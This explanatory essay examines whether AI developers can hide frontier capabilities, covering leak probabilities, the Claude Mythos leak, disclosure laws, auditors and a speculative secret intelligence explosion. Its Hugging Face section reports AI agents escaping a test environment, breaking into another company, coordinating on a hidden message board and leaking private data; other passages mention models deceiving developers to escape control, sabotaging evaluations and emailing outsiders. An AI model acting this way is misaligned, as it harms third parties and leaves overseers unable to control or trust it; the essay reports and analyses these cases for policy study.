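Kimi K3.1 Pro does not fit this view well. In Moonshot's own tests, it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of computer tasks, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. In Alibaba's charts, Kimi led by 67.2% to 59.6%. Neither company is neutral, but both sets of results place an open Chinese model close to one of the best American ones. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that Moonshot published the weights anyway. Moonshot may have hurried because the new controls would not cover technology already in the public domain, so its next release will be a better test of this view.

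Competition within China also makes it harder to profit from closing a model. Alibaba charges $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens for Qwen4-Max, which is closed. Moonshot charges $2 and $10 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights customers can download. So far, therefore, Alibaba has not used secrecy to charge more. It could do so more easily if Moonshot and DeepSeek stopped publishing.

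Others see openness as a lasting state strategy. The best evidence is the proposed automatic licences, along with a promise of easier technology exports to members of a new international AI organisation that China supports. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), published in the state-run *Global Times*, says that China still encourages open-source development. But the government has good reason to say so while foreign customers are worried about new controls. DeepSeek chose openness before the government had done much to promote it, so official support may last only while the results suit Beijing.

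The government's actions fit a narrower policy better than they fit either view. The government has let companies publish general-purpose models, proposed bans on some offensive hacking tools, and tried to stop foreigners from acquiring Chinese companies and their know-how. This policy could last for some time after Chinese developers catch up, but probably not if their general-purpose models became as dangerous as the hacking tools the government wants to ban.

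### Are stronger Chinese models already hidden?

When Alex Stamos speculated about unreleased Chinese models, he was mainly warning against American complacency. He told Axios that it was "arrogant and foolish" to assume that Americans must have the best systems, but he cited no particular Chinese model.

The ministry's meetings show that Chinese companies have unreleased models, as every active developer does. Moonshot has published a comparison between one of its unreleased models and the public version. The released Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the problems in a difficult cybersecurity test, while an unreleased version without its restrictions solved 90.5%. Moonshot also said that the released model was still behind the best closed models in cybersecurity.

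A hidden Chinese model far ahead of the American ones would be harder to explain. ChinaTalk reports Epoch AI's estimate that the largest released Chinese models took about 2 × 10^25 computing operations to train, a fifth of the draft's threshold. The estimate cannot cover secret projects, but such a project would need either a large stock of chips that Chinese companies badly want for their own products or a training method much more efficient than any they have published.

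## Can an AI company keep a capability secret?

News of Claude Mythos got out about a month after Anthropic's staff began using it, but outsiders knew little about a model Anthropic built in 2022 until METR listed it in 2026. How long a secret lasts depends partly on what a company is hiding. The times in the table are rough estimates from the few known cases.

| What the company hides | How it usually gets out | How long it might stay secret |
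|---|---|---|
| A model's existence | Leaked documents, staff, customers, accidents | Weeks near a launch, years if outsiders aren't looking |
| Its level of capability | The same ways, plus unusual results | About as long, though outsiders get only a rough idea |
| The method | Staff who change jobs, hackers | Months for the main idea, longer for the details |
| The weights | Theft, or people who were given copies | Possibly for good, unless a capable state wants them |

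### The leak of Claude Mythos

Anthropic let its staff use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage internal systems. Thirty days later, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that the company had left a draft announcement publicly accessible. Anthropic's publishing software made uploaded files public by default, which had exposed nearly 3,000 unpublished files. Two security researchers found the material separately. Anthropic blamed human error and removed public access to the files when Fortune alerted it.

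The draft revealed that Mythos existed and roughly how good it was. It described the model as larger than Anthropic's Opus models, expensive to run, and far ahead of any other model at hacking. The leak revealed much less about how Mythos was built. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the files did not involve its core infrastructure or AI systems. Five days later, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had also accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code. Competitors could study how that tool worked, but the code did not include the weights of the model behind it.

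The first leak was probably an accident too. The files included plans for a private retreat for European chief executives and a document about an employee's parental leave, and Anthropic had no obvious reason to publish either.

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, so the leak revealed it only 12 days early. Secrets are hardest to keep just before a launch, when customers are testing the model and marketing staff are writing about it. A company that never plans to sell a model avoids both risks.

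### What the Hugging Face attack revealed

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including one it never meant to release. AI agents running on these models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had compromised its systems, but nobody had yet traced the agent to OpenAI. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

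In that statement, OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it said the second model was an internal research prototype. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) then named it Internal Model 1, compared its scale to that of GPT-5.6 Sol, and disclosed that training runs for several such research models had begun in May and June. OpenAI also published fragments of its agents' raw reasoning, which it normally hides from customers. Outsiders therefore learned of the model within about two months of its training, and learned something about its capability and faults.

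An accident can expose a model that a company had not planned to mention, but the company may still control much of what the public learns. Hugging Face could see what the agents had done to its servers, but OpenAI supplied the information about the model. A less forthcoming company might have admitted the attack without describing the model as more capable than its best product. Forlini points out that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents.

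### Stealing methods and weights

Researchers who change jobs take methods with them, and hackers can find methods in ordinary office messages. According to AI Frontiers, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and obtained information about how its researchers design models. Employees sometimes steal documents. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. He had uploaded files to a personal account for about a year.

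Weights are harder to steal than the method because the files are so large. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte, which would need about 22 hours to send at 100 megabits per second. A company can limit outgoing traffic and investigate large transfers. But a thief who gets the weights has a working model at once and doesn't have to pay to train one, as a thief with only the method would.

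The best-known leaks of weights came after developers gave outsiders copies. Meta's first Llama model appeared online in March 2023, about a week after the company began sharing it with researchers. In January 2024, an employee of an early customer of the French developer Mistral leaked a Mistral model. Developers that host their models avoid this problem, but they can still lose control of who uses the models. AI Frontiers reports that in July 2025 an employee of the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models.

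No theft of a leading closed model's weights appears to have become public. That is weak evidence that none has happened, since a spy agency would not announce one. In 2024 the research organisation RAND defined five levels of security for AI companies. The fifth should withstand the world's most capable attackers. Google described its safeguards for Gemini 2.5 as in line with the second level.

### Traces outside the company

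A developer cannot easily hide a large data centre, its electricity supply or its chip orders. These show how much computing power the developer has, but it could use the same building to run a chatbot or train a secret model. An analyst might notice that a company had far more chips than its customers could be using. To be confident of this, the analyst would need to know how much computing power each public model requires, which companies seldom disclose.

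Using a hidden model can also reveal it. If a company suddenly published solutions to a dozen famous mathematical problems, people would suspect that it had a new system. The Allies had a similar problem after they broke German codes in the Second World War, so they sometimes sent an aircraft to fly within sight of a convoy they already knew about. The Germans would then blame the aircraft rather than suspect their codes had been broken. An AI company could credit its human researchers with a result, or use the model only for work that outsiders never see.

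### How many people can know?

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how the risk of a leak grows. Let p be the chance that one person leaks the secret in a year, N the number of people who know it, and t the number of years. Each person stays quiet for a year with probability 1 − p, so the chance of at least one leak is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(Nt).

The table uses a p of 0.001, or one in a thousand.

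| People who know | Three months | One year | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 5% | 22% |
| 500 | 12% | 39% | 92% |
| 2,000 | 39% | 86% | Almost 100% |

If each person who knows a secret has about a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, 50 people could probably keep it for years, while 2,000 would have about an 86% chance of leaking it within one. But the 0.1% is a guess, and the results depend heavily on it. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimated the rate from three exposed scandals. The lowest estimate, about 0.0004%, came from PRISM, the American surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The highest, about 0.0245%, came from misleading forensic work at the FBI. At those rates, the chance that at least one of 2,000 people leaks within a year is about 1% or 39%.

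Grimes also used a different formula. At a p of 0.001, it gives a group of 2,000 people a 58% chance of leaking within a year, because it uses the chance of at least one leak in a year as the average number of leaks per year. That average can never exceed one, so even a group of a million would have only a 63% chance of leaking within the first year. For 50 people, the two formulas agree at about 5%. Grimes later adjusted his equation in *Correction* (2016) for groups that grow or shrink, as AI projects usually do.

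Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes studied only secrets that came out. His estimates of p may therefore be too high. They may also be too low, because he counted all of the NSA's roughly 30,000 employees as knowing about PRISM, to be generous to the conspirators, when far fewer probably did. Another of his cases, the Tuskegee study of untreated syphilis, was barely a secret, since its researchers published their findings in medical journals.

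Hagen also reports the philosopher M Dentith's objection that the people who exposed these scandals had discovered them and were not conspirators themselves. Counting only the researchers on a secret AI project could likewise miss many of the people who might expose it. The Mythos draft, for instance, leaked through the company's blog software.

The formula assumes that each person decides independently whether to leak. In practice, a dispute inside a company can make many people willing to talk at once. Suppose p is 0.0001 in a calm year and 0.0091 in a year of conflict, and one year in ten brings conflict. The average p is still 0.001, but the overall chance that at least one of 2,000 people leaks in a given year falls from 86% to about 26%. That chance is about 18% in a calm year and nearly 100% in a year of conflict.

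p also changes with the secret. An employee who would never discuss an ordinary product might go to a journalist about a model that seemed dangerous. Others may stay quiet because they own shares in the company. Even so, the formula is useful for comparing groups of different sizes. A company may also need only a few months of secrecy. Ross adds in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that arguments about loose talk cannot rule out secrecy in a small group that never needs to recruit anyone else.

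### British intelligence and public-key cryptography

Public-key cryptography lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key, and it protects much of the internet's traffic. NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* credits its discovery to three employees of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Ellis suggested in 1970 that it was possible. In 1973 Cocks found a practical method, essentially the one now called RSA, and Williamson soon found another.

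Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who knew nothing of this work, published the idea in the United States in 1976, and RSA's inventors described their method a year later. GCHQ waited until December 1997 to begin publishing six internal papers on the subject, dated 1970 to 1987, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. Diffie accepted the British claim.

GCHQ hid its work on public-key cryptography for more than 20 years, but it had the idea to itself for only about six years, and Cocks's method for about four. It is not clear that GCHQ gained much in that time. Schneier on Security's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* notes that the first military device to use public-key cryptography dates from the 1980s, long after academics had published the idea.

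With a p of 0.001, the formula would give a 70% chance of a leak if 50 people had known the secret for 24 years. GCHQ's staff kept secrets for a living and risked prison for talking, so their p was probably lower. Even so, Diffie heard about the work in the early 1980s and went to see Ellis, who told him little. Diffie was the person most interested in the work, but it did not become public for about another 15 years.

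An AI company would struggle to match that record. Its employees change jobs often, it needs outside money, and it usually wants to use its discoveries straight away. It is just as exposed to independent discovery, because several companies are working on the same problems with similar tools.

### Would AI workers keep secrets better?

AI may make secrecy easier by reducing the number of people who need to know. Today a major advance involves hundreds of engineers, but a few dozen scientists might one day direct thousands of AI agents that do most of the work. A company can record everything an agent writes, erase its memory after each task and block its access to the internet, none of which it could do to an engineer. It could also use AI to monitor employees' computers for signs of a leak. If these changes cut the number of people who know the secret from 2,000 to 50, the chance of a leak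 within a year would fall from 86% to 5%.

The Hugging Face attack is the best evidence against relying on AI agents to keep secrets. OpenAI meant to isolate its agents, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board. Some copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. One OpenAI team had seen an agent using such a board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know the board existed. OpenAI was testing the agents with reduced safeguards, so a company trying hard to protect a secret would probably do better. But copies of a model tend to share its faults, so a flaw that makes one agent leak secrets could affect thousands.

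AI labour also leaves detailed records. METR and Redwood Research studied about 1,300 transcripts of what OpenAI's agents had written and done. An employee who copied such a transcript could prove far more than one who described a conversation. A company could restrict access to the records, but some people would need them to check the agents' work.

The agents might even report the company. In tests Anthropic published in 2025, Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed outsiders about apparent fraud when it had email access and was told to act boldly. A company could try to train this tendency out of its agents.

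The company would still need money and chips. It could sell weaker models to pay for the secret one, and those sales would also explain its large data centres. It would have more trouble explaining why hundreds of engineers had left or moved to other work, and many of them would have a good idea why. Fewer people would know each new secret, but the former staff would remain a risk for a year or two.

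### Would anyone believe a leak?

In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman, Reuters reported that researchers had written to the board to warn of a powerful discovery. Its unnamed sources described a project called Q* that could solve school-level mathematics problems, and said some staff thought it might lead to artificial general intelligence. Reuters had not seen the letter, and The Verge soon quoted a source who denied that the board had received it. Altman later called the report an "unfortunate leak" but did not explain what Q* was.

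Q* was a real project. Reuters reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had renamed it Strawberry, and OpenAI released the resulting model as o1 that September. Readers in 2023 had little way to separate the true part of the story, a new method for reasoning, from the suggestion that humanity might be in danger, so people who called Q* a historic breakthrough or dismissed it as hype were mostly guessing.

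Outsiders have good reason to doubt such stories, because employees of AI companies often hint at astonishing progress, and those hints can raise the value of their shares. Hagen similarly argues that even confessions to conspiracies often fail to persuade the press or experts. A dishonest company could exploit this doubt by spreading false rumours so that nobody would notice a true one, though there is no good evidence that any AI company has done so.

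The Mythos leak was much easier to believe because Fortune had the company's own draft and Anthropic confirmed that the model existed. To be believed, a future leaker would need internal documents, logs or something outsiders could test, such as the solution to an unsolved problem. A regulator with the power to demand records could also check the claim, and the law protects some employees who report to regulators.

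### How long an advantage stays exclusive

Rivals can end a company's advantage by building an equally good model, even if they learn nothing about the hidden one. The lag between the best closed models and the best open ones gives a rough idea of how long this takes. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open models were about three months behind on average. Chinese models, the strongest of which mostly have open weights, were about seven months behind American ones according to a July 2026 estimate.

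These lags start at a closed model's public release, so they exclude the time the developer has already used it internally. Adding Anthropic's release gap of 2 to 4 months gives 5 to 11 months before anyone can download a comparable model. Other closed developers may catch up sooner, though in June Anthropic estimated its lead with Mythos at 6 to 12 months.

A model that never leaves the company could stay ahead for longer, because competitors could not distil it or see its scores. The lag also varies by skill. Open developers can catch up quickly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but they may take longer in areas that depend on private data or very large amounts of computing power.

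## Do disclosure rules change what developers reveal?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful AI models to disclose how they manage safety. These laws mostly require a company to publish documents when it releases a model, but to tell only officials about models it uses internally. A company can therefore obey all of them without telling the public about its best system.

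### What companies must publish

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the United States and notes that the governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same thresholds. No released Chinese model had reached 10^26 operations by October 2026, so the three laws probably don't cover DeepSeek or Moonshot yet.

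*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risk and what they do about the results. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage. When a large developer releases a model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can do this in a system card. The developer may redact trade secrets, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

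None of the three American laws requires a developer to publish benchmark scores, its training method or its rate of improvement. They also define deployment as giving outsiders access, so a model that only staff use never triggers a public report. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* had objected to this emphasis on release, arguing that thieves could steal an unreleased model, employees could misuse it, or the model could sabotage the company's own research.

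The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk", a threshold low enough to cover the largest Chinese models if their developers offer them in Europe. Developers of such models must test them, report serious incidents and keep technical documentation for the European Commission's AI Office. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California's law with the EU's, under which companies disclose directly to regulators. But the EU also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, which none of the three state laws requires.

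### What only officials learn

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. New York and Illinois impose the same duty, but the agency receiving the summaries must agree to any different schedule. All three states exempt these summaries from public records requests.

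The duty covers "any assessment", so a company that did no assessments would have nothing to send. It would still risk a fine, because the law requires it to follow its published framework, which must explain how it manages risks from internal use.

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the systemic-risk threshold, even if the model hasn't been released. But the rules mainly concern models that companies put on the market, and the law's preamble excludes models used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product. The rules probably wouldn't cover a research prototype that a company never intends to sell.

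Incident reports also go to officials, but the American definition of a critical incident is narrow. Stealing a model's weights would not count if nobody was hurt. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face might qualify under a clause about models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, but only if the attack also increased the risk of a catastrophe and the test was not designed to provoke such deception.

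| Law | In effect | Incident deadline | Maximum fine | Whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation | Own chapter |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | No section |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Own section |
| EU AI Act | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | General EU directive |

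The deadlines also start at different points. California's starts when a company discovers the incident. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a company must report within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it gains less by continuing to investigate before it reports. Illinois uses similar wording. New York's governor signed the final version in March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the changes brought the act closer to California's law.

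The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every 11 minutes. A European fine could hurt, because 3% of a year's revenue at that rate would be about $1.4 billion.

### What whistleblowers can report

California and Illinois forbid developers to punish certain employees for reporting dangers, or to use contracts to silence them. The protection covers staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers inside the company, and in Illinois also to the state's emergency agency. These provisions do not protect employees who go to journalists.

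The employee must reasonably believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or has violated the act. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates on any investigation. In California, if an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

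These rules make it riskier for a company to present a weak test as a thorough one. All three states forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a safety researcher who saw the company do this could report it. But an employee who knows only that the company has a remarkable unreleased model has nothing illegal to report.

Other staff must rely on general employment law. All staff in New York must do the same because the RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, though the state's labour law protects employees who report public dangers to officials.

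### How a rule can encourage or discourage disclosure

If only one company publishes its risk assessments, its rivals can learn from them while it learns nothing from theirs. Suppose two rivals would each gain public trust worth $5 million by publishing, but lose $10 million because the other would learn from their assessments. Suppose also that seeing the other's assessments would be worth $8 million to each. A company that published alone would lose $5 million overall. If a law made both publish, each would gain $3 million, so both may welcome the law even though neither would publish voluntarily.

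A leading developer has less to learn from a rival that is behind. If the rival's assessments are worth only $3 million to the leader, the leader still loses $2 million under the rule and has reason to oppose it.

A rule that imposes burdens above a capability threshold gives companies a reason to make their models appear to fall below it. Under the American laws, each developer also defines its own capability thresholds and can be fined for breaking its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework promised. OpenAI denied this and said the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. Such disputes might lead developers to make their frameworks vaguer.

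Confidential reporting avoids much of the harm disclosure can do to a company, since rivals and customers never see the reports. METR, which wants more openness about nonpublic models, concedes that hiding a model's existence gives some protection against theft. But confidentiality also prevents voters, investors and outside scientists from knowing whether officials understood the reports or acted on them. California's first annual summary of incident reports is not due until January 2027. It will combine and anonymise the incidents, and the law does not require it to cover the internal-use assessments.

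SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. A strict enough secrecy clause in a Pentagon contract could therefore keep some information from California officials.

### Testers who depend on goodwill

Most outside testing is still voluntary. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some testers now had days instead of weeks to study a model before release, and that several groups often shared a single connection with limited usage. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said that because companies grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side", and he thought this led to the short deadlines and limited access.

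A tester who publishes an embarrassing result may lose access to the next model. Testers may soften their conclusions to avoid this, though the report contains no example of a tester doing so.

Illinois will be the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move beyond relying on documents that developers write themselves. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 also required annual independent audits, but the final law did not. The audits would have started in 2030, a date the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee chose to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow.

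The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer, from 2028, to hire an auditor each year and show it unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer and auditor cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. But the developer still chooses the auditor, which may want to be rehired the next year. The audit also checks whether the developer followed the law and its own framework, so a developer could pass without revealing how fast its models were improving.

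Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like its own staff's, could learn much more. In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed them for the whole industry and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees this kind of access, which is stronger than what Illinois will require, but Anthropic can withdraw it. OpenAI's progress is less clear, and the three-week review of its agent monitoring was much narrower than permanent access.

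Later that month, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so an auditor could not use it to demand documents from a company that refused. It might have some indirect legal effect, because a company that claimed to have passed an audit it had failed could break the state laws on misleading statements. Anthropic would also have to answer to its shareholders under securities law.

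### Giving rivals access to internal models

One proposal would make a developer offer any model it uses internally to researchers at competing companies. It is meant to weaken the incentive to automate AI research. At present, a company with the best programming model can use it to build better models of every other kind, while its competitors work with weaker tools. Companies already guard this advantage. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude shortly before GPT-5 launched.

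Suppose a company could spend $1 billion to build a better research model that would bring in $700 million in sales and give it a research lead worth $800 million. It would gain $500 million. If rivals could use the model as soon as the company's own staff did, the lead would disappear and the company would lose $300 million. It would do better to let a competitor build the model, and to spend its own money on something it needn't share, such as scientific data. But if sales alone brought in more than $1 billion, the company would build the model anyway, and programming tools already earn AI companies a great deal.

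The rule would also let rivals see how far a company had got, so it would have less time to pull ahead in secret. Safety teams elsewhere might find faults that the developer had missed, perhaps including faults in the prototype that took part in the Hugging Face attack.

A company reluctant to share its best model with rivals could offer them a weakened version, charge a prohibitive price or limit them to a few questions a day. It could also restrict the model to a small team and call their use an experiment. To stop this, inspectors would have to compare what the company's staff used with what its rivals received.

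Sharing could also make the race more dangerous, at least at first, by helping companies that had fallen behind catch up. With enough access, rivals could distil the model without the weights. Sharing would also give thousands more people access to a system that its developer considered too dangerous to sell, and any of them might misuse it or let an intruder use their account.

### Using only released models for research

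Brinton's alternative would let developers use only publicly released models for their AI research. A company could still build a stronger model but could not use it to design the next one until everyone else had access. At Anthropic's recent pace, its researchers would have been working with tools roughly two to four months older.

The rule would remove one reward for withholding a model, but it would also make caution harder. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to choose between safety and its own research speed when it withheld Mythos Preview. If the company judged a model too dangerous to release, it would have to slow its research, which is the purpose of the rule. But the pressure to avoid slowing down could also lead it to underestimate the danger and release the model to everyone, including criminals and foreign spies.

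This rule would also give governments more power over research. If it had been in force when export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June, the company might have had to stop using the model to build its successor.

Developers could most easily evade the rule by releasing a heavily filtered version of a model and keeping the unfiltered one for staff. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model with different safeguards, so a regulator would have to decide whether releasing Fable made it legal to do research with Mythos. It is just as unclear what counts as research. Developers train and test new models on programming problems, so a company could describe useful work by an unreleased model as a test.

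Sharing with competitors is better for a dangerous model, because the public never gets access to it. Brinton's rule suits a safe model that a company is withholding for commercial reasons, since the public benefits and the risk is small. Neither approach would work unless someone could check which models a company's employees were running, and embedded evaluators are the most likely people to do that.

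### Has any rule produced a new disclosure?

There is little evidence that these AI laws have led developers to reveal anything important. In SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so the frameworks they publish now don't show that the law had an effect. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025 because of SB 53, but that framework dealt largely with risks that the company's voluntary policy already covered. The law may have had more effect on the confidential summaries, but the public cannot see them.

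Securities law provides the best example. It gave Anthropic good reason to admit in its S-1 that it had been slow to notice when its research sped up. Anthropic might have admitted this anyway, but damages in a shareholder lawsuit could far exceed SB 53's $1 million fine, which only California's attorney general can seek.

The new laws should have the most effect on companies that used to disclose the least. xAI tied for last on the 2025 Transparency Index, so comparing what it published before and after January 2026 would be a better test of the laws than anything Anthropic publishes. The EU's training-data summaries are another promising test, because the whole industry has been especially secretive about training data.

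## Which incentives grow as AI becomes strategically decisive?

Most AI companies have so far made money by selling access to their models, so they have had to tell customers what the models can do. They may have less reason to be open if a model becomes more valuable for building better AI than for answering customers' questions.

In this section, the product stage is when AI is valuable mainly for what customers will pay. In the research stage, AI greatly speeds up its owner's work on AI. In the decisive stage, it could give its owner a military, economic or technical advantage that rivals could not soon match. Anthropic was probably entering the research stage in late 2026. Its progress had sped up, but The Indian Express notes that people still controlled the research and mostly used AI as an assistant.

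The ratings in the table are rough judgements. The first five motives favour showing a capability, and the last four favour hiding it.

| Motive | Product stage | Research stage | Decisive stage | Why it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impress investors | Strong | Strong | Uncertain | Computing costs more, but a state might pay |
| Win customers | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Weaker models can bring in revenue |
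| Attract recruits | Strong | Moderate | Weak | AI does more of the work |
| Influence officials | Moderate | Strong | Strong | Officials take a closer interest |
| Agree limits with rivals | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Losing a race, or winning it carelessly, costs more |
| Keep a research tool from rivals | Weak | Strong | Strong | One lead helps to build the next |
| Prevent copying and theft | Moderate | Strong | Very strong | A thief gains more |
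| Avoid state control | Weak | Moderate | Strong | The state has more to gain from control |
| Avoid public alarm | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | The danger is greater |

Theft becomes more damaging to the leader. Stealing a chatbot saves the thief the expense of training one, but a thief with enough computing power to run a stolen automated researcher could use it to catch up.

Recruitment becomes a weaker reason to advertise capabilities as AI takes over junior researchers' work. A company would still compete for the few scientists who direct the AI, but it could show them its best system in private.

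Government interest may lead a company to tell officials more about its models and everyone else less. Officials might insist on this if they thought a model could decide a war. A company that feared a government takeover could hide the model from officials too, though there is little sign of this so far.

### Research as the best use of a model

Stix and colleagues expected companies to keep more of their best models to themselves once those models could do AI research. Researchers are a developer's scarcest and most valuable workers. A company that could automate their jobs might go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, which could be worth much more to it than the income from selling its models.

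A company can sell a model while using it for research, so the model's research value alone doesn't explain secrecy. But some of the customers may be competitors. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its rivals and its new model doubles the speed of research. If it keeps the model to itself for six months, it does work that used to take 12 months while its rivals do six months' work, so its lead grows to nine months' work. If it sells the model and everyone benefits equally, its lead stays at three. Stix and colleagues thought a company in a winner-takes-all market might therefore release nothing highly capable until it had a "champion".

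Customers and researchers also need the same chips. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power. Using s units to serve customers brings in 20√s, and using the other r units for research adds k√r to its future value. In either use, each extra unit adds less than the one before, and the total value is highest when r/s = (k/20)².

| Value of research, k | Units for research | Units for customers | Revenue |
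|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 80 | 179 |
| 20 | 50 | 50 | 141 |
| 40 | 80 | 20 | 89 |

When research becomes four times as valuable, the company gives up half its revenue, even if it has no wish to hide anything.

Anthropic's staff already seem to value their newest model highly. The Indian Express reports that in METR's informal polls they claimed double the productivity gain that staff had claimed with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The polls are a poor measure of productivity, but employees who believe their own answers would be reluctant to lose the model.

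### The argument for a secret intelligence explosion

A 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, takes this reasoning furthest. An intelligence explosion is a period of extremely fast progress in which AI speeds up AI research and soon surpasses people in every important field. The essay describes a secret one as somewhat unlikely but plausible and worrying.

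The author noted that companies at the time rarely had internal models much better than their public ones. Several pressures might change that. Companies would care less about attracting millions of users once their best systems worked mainly on research. Their government would want those systems for national security, and large military projects are usually secretive. Companies might also hide an intelligence explosion because news of it could make rivals race harder or frighten the public into demanding a halt.

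Oversight could fail even if nobody tried to evade it. Outside evaluators who lacked the newest AI would struggle to keep up with companies that used it every day. A government institute might refuse to use a company's model in its testing, for fear that the model would secretly sabotage the work.

According to one author, AI workers would make it easier for a company to keep an intelligence explosion secret. The explosion might also last only a few months, and the company would have built most of its data centres beforehand. The important decisions might already have been made by the time outsiders understood what had happened.

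### Paying for a secret project

The author suggested three reasons why companies were not already working in secret. Some founders, including Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg, seemed to enjoy building in public, and a well-known product attracted staff and investors. Founders might change their minds as the stakes rose, and AI might replace many of the staff. That left the need for investors' money as the main obstacle to secrecy.

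In one essay's rough guess, an intelligence explosion could cost anything from $70 million to $2 trillion, with $10 billion to $100 billion as the main case. Private investors have paid for projects of that size before. The essay's examples include the Channel Tunnel, at $21 billion in today's money, and the Gorgon gas project in Australia, at $54 billion. But those investors knew what they were paying for and could watch the construction, and the tunnel's original shareholders still lost most of their money.

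A company could also pay for the secret model by selling weaker ones. Suppose these sales bring in $60 billion a year, while serving customers costs $25 billion and everything else costs $15 billion. That leaves $20 billion for the secret project. If a competitor's better model takes 30% of the sales, and the cost of serving customers falls in proportion, only $9.5 billion is left. The company would then have to improve its products or shrink the project. One proposed solution is to use its hidden advances to make small, cheap models that match the best public ones.

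Another possibility was to give limited access to a few industries that profit greatly from each clever employee, such as quantitative finance, or to compete in those industries directly. That might pay for a modest project. Jane Street, one of the most successful trading firms, earned about $20.5 billion from trading in 2024, so even taking over a business of that size would not quickly pay for a $100 billion project. Unusually large profits might also make other traders suspicious.

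A government could afford the whole project but would want to supervise it, so some officials would know what was happening. The author doubted that all the important officials would.

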